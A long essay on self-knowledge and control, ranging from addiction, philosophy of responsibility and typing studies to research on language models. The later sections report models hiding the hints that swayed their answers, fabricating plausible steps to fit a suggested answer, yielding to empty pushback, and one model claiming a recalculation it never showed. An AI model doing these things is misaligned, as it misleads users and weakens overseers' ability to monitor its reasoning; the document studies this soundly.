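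### "I can't stop" and "I can stop any time"

A removal test shows whether someone endorses a choice without its suspected cause, but she might be unable to stop whether or not she endorses it. Nautilus recounts a case from 1986 in which an American woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and a control that let her adjust the current. She found that the stimulation gave her erotic pleasure. Over two years she came to spend whole days using it, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. The stimulation was about as reversible as a treatment can be, and she controlled it, but she went on until her family pressed her to seek help.

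Some people with drug addictions say that they can't stop, and others say that they could stop whenever they liked. Researchers can test the first claim by offering a reason to stop. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, Higgins, Budney and colleagues (1994) gave 40 people the same therapy. For the first 12 weeks, half of them also earned vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. The first clean sample was worth $2.50, each further one in a row was worth $1.25 more than the last, and a positive sample reset the value to $2.50. Over 24 weeks, the longest run of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group. However, 75 per cent of the voucher group completed treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. People who drop out stop giving samples, so some of the difference in abstinence may reflect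 attendance.

In a larger trial, *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation*, Volpp, Troxel and colleagues (2009) studied 878 smokers employed by an American company. All received information about programmes for quitting, and about half could also earn up to $750, mostly for passing tests that showed they had stopped. Nine or 12 months after joining the trial, 14.7 per cent of those offered money had stopped, compared with 5.0 per cent of the rest. Six months later, with no more money on offer, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent.

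About one smoker in ten therefore quit because of the money. If any of these people had said beforehand that nothing could make them stop, they were wrong. But about 85 per cent of those offered money were still smoking, and the trial cannot show whether they were unable to stop or would have stopped for $7,500. Neither trial was designed to compare people's success with what they had said about their own control, so the results are evidence about the general claim that addicts cannot stop, not about the accuracy of any one person's report.

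"I can stop any time" can mean stopping for a day or staying stopped. Most smokers can do the first, since they sleep, fly and sit through films without smoking, but the second is much harder. *Shape of the relapse curve and long-term abstinence among untreated smokers* (Hughes, Keely and Naud, 2004) reviewed studies of people who tried to quit without help, and found that only 3 to 5 per cent of attempts led to six to 12 months of abstinence. Most people relapsed within eight days. These figures don't refute a smoker who says she could stop but has never wanted to, but they are a good reason not to take her word for it.

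Whether a person can stop also depends on circumstances. The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to narcotics in Vietnam. About half of them used heroin again after coming home, but only about one in eight became addicted again within three years. A soldier who said in Vietnam that he could not stop may have been right while he was there, even if he was able to stop once he got home.

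### Is addiction compulsive?

Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued in 1997 that drug use begins voluntarily but that prolonged use changes the brain and makes it compulsive. The psychologist Gene Heyman and the philosopher Hanna Pickard dispute the claim of compulsion, using evidence like that from the incentive trials. They reason that a compulsion in the strict sense would persist whatever the incentive, as seizures do, but people with addictions take fewer drugs when they are rewarded for abstaining.

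That argument is effective against the idea that a craving is irresistible at the moment it strikes. It is less effective against a weaker claim about control over time. The philosopher Chandra Sripada argued in 2018 that somebody might be able to resist every single craving and still have lost control, because self-control occasionally fails and cravings keep coming. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman has ten cravings a day and resists each with a probability of 99 per cent. If the cravings are independent, the probability that she gets through a 30-day month without a lapse is

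0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

She can truthfully say that she could resist any single craving and that she can't stay clean for a month. Suppose that vouchers make her slightly more vigilant, so that she resists each craving with a probability of 99.9 per cent. Her chance of a clean month rises to about 74 per cent. A small change in her control over each craving would look like a dramatic response to incentives, but her success with the vouchers would not show that she could have managed without them.

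Neil Levy, also a philosopher, argues that the problem lies in the addict's judgement. An addict who has sincerely resolved to stop often changes her mind when the drug is near, and takes it because she thinks it best at that moment. She is then doing what she wants, but she cannot make her earlier decision last. This would explain why the same person might say "I can't stop" in the morning and "I wanted it" in the evening without lying either time.

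So the dispute is partly about what "compulsion" means. The incentive trials rule out compulsion in the strictest sense for a good number of people. They don't show whether those people have as much control as someone without an addiction, and relapse rates suggest that many have much less.

### Endorsing a desire and responding to reasons

Which test matters most depends on what we think freedom is. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt held that people have desires about their own desires. An addict wants the drug, but he may also want that desire not to move him. Frankfurt called him an unwilling addict and thought he does not take the drug of his own free will. A willing addict has an equally powerful craving but is glad of it, and would try to bring it back if it faded. He could not stop if he tried, so his will is not free, but Frankfurt thought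 he takes the drug freely and is responsible for taking it.

That last detail is a removal test. It also resembles the choice of Leentjens's patient, who was free of the current's effects when he asked for it to be restored. On Frankfurt's view, someone who fails a stopping test may still have acted freely, as the willing addict does.

Frankfurt's account depends heavily on endorsement, however, and we usually learn what people endorse by asking them. An addict who says he is happy to be one may have talked himself into it because stopping is so hard. The account also has trouble when the suspected cause produces the endorsement as well as the desire. In later work, Frankfurt developed the idea that what someone wholeheartedly endorses is authentically hers. Pugh and colleagues discuss Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope's objection that a patient struggling to work out which desires are her own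 gains little from hearing that whichever she embraces will count. An apathetic patient who is content with her apathy passes Frankfurt's test as long as the current stays on. The removal test is therefore best seen as an addition to his account that checks whether the endorsement depends on the same cause as the desire.

In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) look instead at how the behaviour comes about. They say a person has guidance control over an action when the process that produced it is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. She must recognise reasons for doing otherwise in a pattern that others can understand, and the process must lead her to act on such a reason in at least some possible situation. This supports the reasons test. A smoker who quits for $750 has shown that her smoking can respond to a reason, and one who knows $750 is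 a good reason but carries on smoking may still be responsive to a stronger one.

Critics think the second requirement is too easy to meet. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a man so afraid of leaving his house that he would miss his daughter's wedding, but who would run outside if the house caught fire. He would respond to one extreme reason, but it seems wrong to conclude that he stays in freely. The same doubt applies to an addict who would refuse a drug only if a police officer were watching. It seems better to treat responsiveness as a matter of degree and ask how many ordinary reasons would change what someone does. While manic, Leentjens's patient ran up debts that would have deterred him in his normal state, which suggests that his responsiveness was much reduced, though not necessarily gone.

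Fischer and Ravizza argue that a person can guide an action without having been able to do otherwise. They describe a learner driver, Sally, in a car with a second set of controls. She turns right because she wants to, but if she had tried to turn left, her instructor would have taken over and steered the car right. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she guided it. An observer who tested Sally by asking her to turn left would see the instructor take over, and might wrongly infer that she had not been guiding the car a moment earlier.

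### Free choices that nobody can undo

Whether an act can be undone is a poor guide to whether someone did it freely. A woman who gives her brother a kidney cannot get it back. But if she thought about it for months, and would have refused if his own kidneys had recovered or her doctor had advised against it, her choice responded to reasons as well as any choice does. The evidence for this is what she would have done before the operation if the circumstances had been different. Later regret would show that she no longer endorses the choice, but not that she lacked control when she signed the consent form.

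Conversely, Maria can open the window a minute after a compulsion made her shut it. This undoes the result, but she could not have prevented the act, and tomorrow she will shut the window again. Similarly, a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint may get it back from the police the same afternoon. Correcting a mistake requires more than the means to repair it, because the person must also notice the error.

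Being able to reverse a choice can also change how people feel about it, which complicates the removal test. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported in 2002 that photography students who had to keep the print they chose came to like it more than students who could still exchange it. The kidney donor who says years later that she would do it again may be reporting a lasting value, or she may have come to accept a choice she cannot reverse.

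Who controls the reversal also matters. Pugh argues that stimulation supports patients' autonomy because they can try it and learn what it is like before deciding whether to continue. But Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, point out that these patients depend largely on a doctor to adjust the device, whereas somebody taking pills can simply stop. The man who chose the psychiatric ward could not easily revisit his decision, because carrying it out took away the competence he had when he made it, though his doctors could still switch off the current and ask him again.

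## What does self-correction show about control?

People can correct an action without correcting their account of it, or correct the account without correcting the action. A typist may delete a wrong letter and say afterwards that she made no errors. She may also blame her keyboard for a misprint, then withdraw the excuse when she rereads the page and realises the mistake was hers, but leave the misprint there.

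Correcting an action is good evidence that an aim is guiding it. If the window sticks and Maria pushes harder, she is trying to shut it and not just leaning on the frame. But a woman with a compulsion to shut windows would push harder too, so Maria's persistence doesn't show that she could have given up the aim. Self-correction doesn't require a view of what one is doing either, since a thermostat corrects its errors without one.

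### What typists do and what they report

In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly altered what skilled typists saw on the screen. Sometimes the computer corrected a typist's error, and sometimes it inserted an error into a word she had typed correctly. When asked about errors, the typists mostly went by the screen, taking credit for the corrected words and accepting blame for the inserted errors. But their typing speed depended on which keys they had pressed. Typists usually slow down after a mistake, and these typists slowed down after their real errors, even when the screen showed the right word, but not after the inserted ones.

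*Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* relates this to a theory with two control loops, an inner loop that handles the keystrokes and an outer loop that checks the words on the screen. Typists rely mainly on the outer loop when deciding whether they made an error, so their behaviour can reflect errors they do not report. But the slowing is an average over many words, so it is weak evidence about any single word. Typists are sensible to trust the screen, which is almost always right outside a laboratory.

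Typists can also correct a real error and then fail to report it. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) gave people 1.8 seconds to type each word they heard, then asked whether they had made an error. The instructions stressed that corrected errors counted. In the first study, typists used the backspace key on 900 words and reported no error on 19.2 per cent of them. In the second, they had to type out "yes" or "no", which made accidental answers less likely, and they reported no error on 10.3 per cent of the 3,817 words on which they had used backspace.

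In the second study, typists who had used the backspace but denied making an error then had to say whether they had tried to correct anything. Pinet and Nozari report that the typists denied this as well in 61 per cent of cases, but the paper gives the count for those cases, 241, for a different group of trials too, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

The typists might have noticed the corrections they didn't report and forgotten them a moment later. Pinet and Nozari think they didn't, because people remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, and unreported corrections were no rarer there. This isn't decisive, since a hurried typist could lose track of a correction for reasons unrelated to its position. Either way, the typist gives a false account of what her own hands did a second or two earlier. Still, typists did report an error on most of the words they had corrected.

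### Recovering awareness from a video

Some patients with anosognosia cannot move an arm but may still be able to correct what they say about it. In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and three colleagues described a woman with severe anosognosia after a recent stroke. When they filmed her and showed her the recording, she acknowledged her paralysis, and her awareness lasted. Her arm was as paralysed as before, so her account had improved without any gain in control.

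The video succeeded even though her own motionless arm had been in front of her all along. One explanation, which fits the rubber-hand experiment, is that a patient watching a recording is not trying to move, so she has no intention to mistake for movement. This was a single case, and many patients regain awareness without treatment in the weeks after a stroke, but the timing makes coincidence unlikely. Researchers have since adapted the procedure for two more patients with severe anosognosia.

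Her reaction also gives her doctors some reason to trust what she says next. If another patient had watched the same film and insisted that the camera was faulty, that would suggest that evidence had little influence on what that patient said about her arm, even on days when she happened to be right.

### Using and weighing information

A patient's legal capacity to make a medical decision also depends partly on whether information can influence her. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an adult lacks the capacity to make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. An unwise choice does not by itself show incapacity. Capacity under the Act does not depend on whether she feels free or could have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances.

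A case from 1997, before the Act, shows why weighing matters. A pregnant woman known as MB agreed to a caesarean section but refused the anaesthetic needle because needles terrified her. The Court of Appeal held that her panic had temporarily taken away her capacity. At the critical moment, her fear kept her wish for the operation, and everything the doctors had told her, from affecting her decision.

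A doctor can test this by changing a relevant fact. If a patient refuses an operation because she fears a general anaesthetic, the doctor can offer a local one. The patient may still refuse, but she should be able to explain why the offer makes no difference. This applies the reasons test from the previous section in conversation.

Interviews are limited because they mostly test what people say. Some people with frontal lobe damage can explain very sensibly how they would manage their money, and then fail to do it. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox. An assessor who wants to know whether such a person can use information should also find out what happens at home.

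### A stated reason as a commitment

A doctor who changes a fact and waits for the patient's response is holding the patient to her stated reason. Some philosophers think that giving a reason invites others to hold you to it, because it is partly a commitment and not only a description.

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic illustration in her 1957 book *Intention*. A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his record. If the man's own list says "butter", changing the word to "margarine" would be absurd, because the mistake is in what he bought. Anscombe thought a statement of intention resembles the shopper's list, because when it doesn't match what the speaker does, the fault may lie in the action.

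Richard Moran developed a related idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Someone who wants to know whether she intends to take a job usually thinks about the job, not about evidence of her own psychology. Moran discusses a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can treat his resolution as a fact about himself and estimate how long it will last, as a friend might, or he can decide to stand by it. If he could only estimate and not decide, he would be estranged from his own mind, even if his estimate were accurate.

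Victoria McGeer adds that people make many statements about themselves come true by living up to them. If Maria says that she shuts windows because of traffic noise, her colleagues can expect her to open the window when the street is quiet. If she does, she helps make her statement true. If she keeps shutting windows that overlook a silent garden and never explains why, her colleagues may start to doubt her stated reason. A single lapse shows little, because the day might have been cold.

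The theory works best for intentions, which concern what the speaker has yet to do. It works less well for past choices, since nothing Maria does today can change why she acted yesterday. Suppose the finance minister who taxed sugary drinks to help her husband's company cites child obesity, and then feels obliged to tax the company's drinks as well. She has begun to act for the reason she gave, but it was not her reason for introducing the tax. The same is true of the choice-blindness participants who later chose the face they had been tricked into defending.

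Later conduct is therefore evidence of what someone values now, but it is evidence about an earlier choice only if she had the same motives then. A speaker can still withdraw a bad explanation of a past choice. If a colleague points out that Maria also shuts the window on quiet days, she can admit that the traffic may not have been the reason. Someone who never withdraws her explanations will sound consistent whether or not they are correct.

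### Language models and their own mistakes

Language models often revise what they have written, and researchers can find out why by replaying the same conversation with one detail changed. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, when the user's message gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, a model pointed out that it should be 2. When Tsui inserted the same words into the model's reply, as if the model had written them, the model ended its reply without correcting them.

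Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the user makes the error and 28 per cent when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65 per cent. The average blind spot for 14 openly available models was 64.5 per cent. These models could evidently fix many of the errors they left uncorrected in their own replies.

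The blind spot appears to come from training, because these models learn to answer questions from examples that rarely show a writer making a mistake and fixing it. When Tsui trained one model further on 5,306 examples that included such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, had small or even negative blind spots.

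The 64.5 per cent figure does not measure how often models overlook errors in normal use, because Tsui wrote or selected the errors. Of the errors that models made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent when Tsui presented the errors as someone else's. They may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest. When an error is presented as someone else's, the model also begins a new reply instead of continuing its own, so the comparison changes two things at once.

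In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models say that they have found an error. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user message, tool output or system memory entry. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected none of 30 false claims in arithmetic problems when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but 26 of 30 when they also appeared as memory entries. The most effective external label significantly raised the rate of explicit rejection in ten of 12 combinations of model and task.

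Chen and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the role label. But the external conditions also repeated the claim, which the baseline did not. In a follow-up test on one model, putting the repeated claim in brackets or tags accounted for part of the increase, and the role label added more.

Models that did not reject the false claim often still worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. The typists who pressed backspace but reported no mistake had similarly corrected an error without acknowledging it. Counting only explicit admissions would therefore underestimate how often models recover from errors, while checking only final answers would miss the false step left in the written reasoning.

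### Giving way under pushback

A model may also change its answer because the user objects. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A common test is to ask "are you sure?" without giving a reason for doubt. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Philippe Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that ten models changed an average of 46 per cent of their answers across seven tasks when challenged this way.

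That figure does not show how much of the change was for the worse. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured changes for the better and for the worse separately, by asking small open models multiple-choice questions, objecting to every answer, and recording the answer they gave after replying. The results depended on how much a model could write before giving its final answer. With at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers but corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

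Some corrections on a multiple-choice test are luck. If Qwen3-4B had dropped wrong answers at the same rate as right ones (13.6 per cent) and then picked one of the other three options at random, it would have corrected about 4.5 per cent of its wrong answers. It actually corrected almost ten times as many, so the extra writing seems to have helped it work out which answers were wrong.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for conversational question answering. Empty challenges made models abandon right answers, but neither challenging the models nor asking again corrected wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference. A model can redo a calculation if it has room to work through it, but thinking for longer will not give it the name of a minor official it never learned.

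Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested much larger commercial models. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. On arithmetic problems, pressure made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers far more often than right ones. It visibly recalculated in 15 per cent of replies when there was no objection, and in 70 to 91 per cent of replies to four of the six politely worded objections. Most of those recalculations reached the correct answer.

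Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently. When it showed no working, it switched sides 98 per cent of the time. In one conversation it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new value that was wrong. Nothing visible in the reply supported its report of self-correction.

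A model can also concede in words without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, opened about 80 per cent of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right", but gave up only 19.7 per cent of its correct answers. Such concessions are therefore a poor measure of how often a model changes its answer.

### Discriminating correction

A system that corrects itself well should revise wrong answers when it receives good evidence and keep right answers when it receives none. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, makes a similar distinction in a test of seven assistants, and finds that a willingness to update does not guarantee that a model accepts the right suggestions and resists the wrong ones. We can express the idea as a single number, discriminating correction:

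D = (rate of revising wrong answers on valid evidence) − (rate of abandoning right answers under empty pressure).

In an invented example, one system revises 90 per cent of its wrong answers when given valid evidence and abandons 85 per cent of its right answers under empty pressure, so D is 5 points. A second system revises 70 per cent of its wrong answers and abandons 10 per cent of its right ones under the same conditions, so D is 60 points. A user who saw only the corrections would prefer the first system, although it changes its answer almost as often without a good reason as with one. D would be 0 for a system that never changed its answer and for one that always changed it.

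*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in four small open models, using questions on general knowledge, fact-checking and arithmetic. The evidence was a reference note. For pressure, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, which is slightly more than an empty challenge. The last column is the difference between the paper's average rates.

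| Model | Wrong answers revised on evidence | Right answers abandoned under pressure | D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 70.5% | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1% | 73.6% | −9.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.8% | 49.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 17.1% | 36.6 |

Qwen3-8B revised the fewest wrong answers but had the best score by a wide margin. On the arithmetic questions alone, it revised 67.3 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 3.9 per cent of its right ones. These rates are close to those of the better invented system.

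Training a model to resist pressure can make D worse. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers on the fact-checking questions, it abandoned them 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also revised wrong answers 53.7 points less often when given evidence, so D fell by 20.8 points and the model became less able to tell good objections from empty ones.

The score depends on the quality of the evidence in the test. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the question is who composed "Violin Concerto No. 1", and the correct answer is given as Max Bruch. Several composers wrote a first violin concerto, so a model that switches to Bruch after reading a note about him may just have learned which one the questioner meant. A model that accepted anything resembling a reference would also score well. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that models were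 most likely to abandon right answers when rebuttals contained citations. A thorough test would therefore include good evidence, bad evidence and pressure without evidence.

A high score also does not mean that challenging a system will improve its answers overall, because a system that is usually right has more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. Suppose the system with a score of 60 is right 95 times out of 100, and a user gives it valid evidence against all five wrong answers and makes empty objections to all 95 right ones. On average, it will correct 3.5 answers and abandon 9.5, leaving it with six fewer right answers than it started with.

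D measures how answers respond to reasons, which is evidence of control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. It does not measure whether the model explains its revisions correctly. A model could drop a wrong answer because of a sound reference note, then generate a false explanation that it had rechecked its arithmetic, and its score would be the same.

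## Do AI models' stated reasons match what moved their answers?

A model's stated reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what influenced the answer. Researchers can rarely list everything that influenced an answer, so they usually test faithfulness by planting one influence and checking whether the model mentions it.

### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. She then asks again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, so she keeps only those cases. She reads the chain of thought in each one and counts how often the hint appears. If 200 answers switched and the hint appears in 50 of the chains of thought, the score is 25 per cent.

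Nisbett and Wilson used much the same method on people. Individual cases are easier to judge with a model, but the researcher may still misjudge a few, because models usually pick their words partly at random and some answers change when the question is repeated. If 20 of the 200 switches would have happened without the hint, the model had no influence to mention in those cases, and 50 mentions among the other 180 would make the score 28 per cent.

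Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased models towards certain answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by giving worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the bias.

The main early measurement came in 2025 from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

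### What newer models mention

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

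These scores are well above 25 per cent, but they do not show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. Differences between tests can therefore affect scores as much as differences between models.

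Young also scored the same cases by having a program search the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and three other models judge whatever the search missed.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, keyword search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
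| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the result depends heavily on the definition of acknowledgement. The keyword method counted nearly all the reasoning as acknowledging the professor, but Claude judged that only about half of it relied on his opinion. A model might write that the professor favours C, say it will check for itself, and then argue for C without admitting that he changed its answer.

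Models acknowledged the stolen answer more often than any other hint, even though using it looks worst. That hint also told them to use the information, which may have made it harder to ignore. They least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency or to an expert's authority. Latané and Darley's participants likewise failed to report a social influence when they denied that bystanders had affected them.

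A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. Keyword searches found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The searches can't establish this, because a model that only restates the question will use the same words, and a short final answer leaves out most of the working anyway.

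### Clues in emails and notes

Exam questions with a planted hint differ from most of what models do at work, where they may read someone's emails or notes before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, clues about what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool. It was either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

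Among answers that matched the user's preference, Gema and colleagues counted those whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it, a stricter standard than a mention. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the clue came from a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although the wording of the clue was identical.

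Some of this drop may not be a failure of reporting. Each scenario appeared with clues for both sides, so a model that ignored the clue could still match it up to about half the time. Across the models, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers matched, depending on the condition. The researchers left out cases in which the model had already taken a side without a clue, but some of the remaining matches could still be coincidences. If clues from tools influenced the models less, more of the matches would be coincidences, and the models would have had less influence to report.

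The researchers also calculated how often models follow a preference silently:

silent following = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of answers that match the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision to tailor. If F is 0.5 and V is 0.4, models follow the preference silently in 30 per cent of cases. An instruction to credit relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven of the 15 models. For Qwen 3.5, however, this happened mostly because silent following rose for clues in the user's message, so the gap narrowed without the reports getting better. Gema and colleagues conclude that reading a model's reasoning may be a less reliable way to monitor it when preferences arrive through tools or raw material.

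Both 2026 studies used open-weight models, so their figures may not hold for the leading closed ones.

### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Suppose the finance minister's interest in her husband's company leads her to read only reports on child obesity, and those reports convince her to tax sugary drinks. If she gives child obesity as her reason, her explanation is true but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes this kind of incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A hint may change the steps that a model writes, and those steps may change the answer, even if the text never mentions the hint.

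The researchers first repeated the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80 per cent of the explanations as unfaithful. They then applied other measures to those explanations. One measure replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning was contributing something. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many combinations of model, question set and hint, and in 60 per cent of cases in one combination, but it usually stayed the same.

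In another test, researchers retrain the model to forget a single written step and check whether its answer changes. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma-3-4B did worse on this test but better on the three-dots test, so the two tests do not measure the same thing.

Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can act. Let p(q, r) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question q and reasoning r. Let q′ be the question with the hint added, and r′ the reasoning that the model wrote after reading q′. Then

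direct effect = p(q′, r) − p(q, r),

indirect effect = p(q, r′) − p(q, r).

The indirect effect is the change in p when the model reads the altered reasoning without the hint. If p(q, r) is 0.10, p(q′, r) is 0.25 and p(q, r′) is 0.40, the direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30. Most of the hint's influence then passes through the written steps, even if they never mention the hint.

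With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. When a data tag revealed the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. When black squares marked the answer, more of the influence passed through the reasoning. In one larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, however, the written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely with the data tag, so something other than the reasoning must have produced any switch to that answer.

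Zaman and Srivastava also asked models the same question many times and measured how often at least one of several explanations mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the figure for Gemma-3-4B was close to 90 per cent for 16 attempts. They take the increase with repeated attempts as a sign that the model uses the hint throughout but does not always have room to say so. But a model that mentions the hint on only 13 per cent of attempts would reach

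1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89,

and a user normally sees one attempt. The figure hardly rose for data tags and black squares, which Zaman and Srivastava count against the idea that models are merely faithful now and then. Yet if a model almost never mentions a hint, 16 attempts will not help much either. Lack of room also fits poorly with Anthropic's finding that reasoning which omitted the hint was longer.

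The automated judge in these experiments found only 31 per cent of the explanations that mentioned the hint, and only 36 per cent of those it flagged actually mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with the three dots and the forgotten steps on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions. The results for repeated attempts still depend on the judge.

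They have a good case that written reasoning can affect an answer without mentioning the hint, but that doesn't mean a reader can learn from the reasoning why the model answered as it did. In a case described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily work out, and suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. Steps like these can make the suggested answer more likely, so a test of indirect effects could count them as contributing. But a reader would think the calculation supported the answer, when the model had chosen the steps to fit it.

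### How Claude added 36 and 59

The researchers found this by tracing which patterns in the model's activations stood for recognisable concepts, and how these patterns influenced one another and the answer. When the model solved a simpler problem, the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step that it wrote down, the square root of 64.

They used the same method to study how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimated the size of the total while another, running in parallel, worked out its last digit exactly. Combining a total in the nineties with a final 5 gives 95.

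When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating. If so, its explanation would be a plausible guess, like those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, and would be right whenever the model happened to work the way people say they do.

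Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, whereas a hint test usually examines reasoning written before the answer. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have used those words to reach the answer, and the same description might have been accurate. Ericsson and Simon drew this distinction between thinking aloud and answering a question afterwards.

The example concerns one sum and one fairly small model. Anthropic's researchers say their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short texts, so they may have missed other paths. Even if they did, an account that mentions only carrying the 1 leaves out how the model got its answer, as long as the two paths they found mainly determine that answer.

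Even when a model writes out steps before answering, they may not show all of its work. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models do better at arithmetic when they process meaningless filler text before answering. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one set of problems rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 51.0 to 61.7 per cent. The filler contained no steps, so the extra work must have happened in the activations. GPT-5.2 gained little from the filler on those problems and did slightly worse with it at multiplication, so models differ in how well they can use filler to do unwritten work.

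### Can models report how they weigh things?

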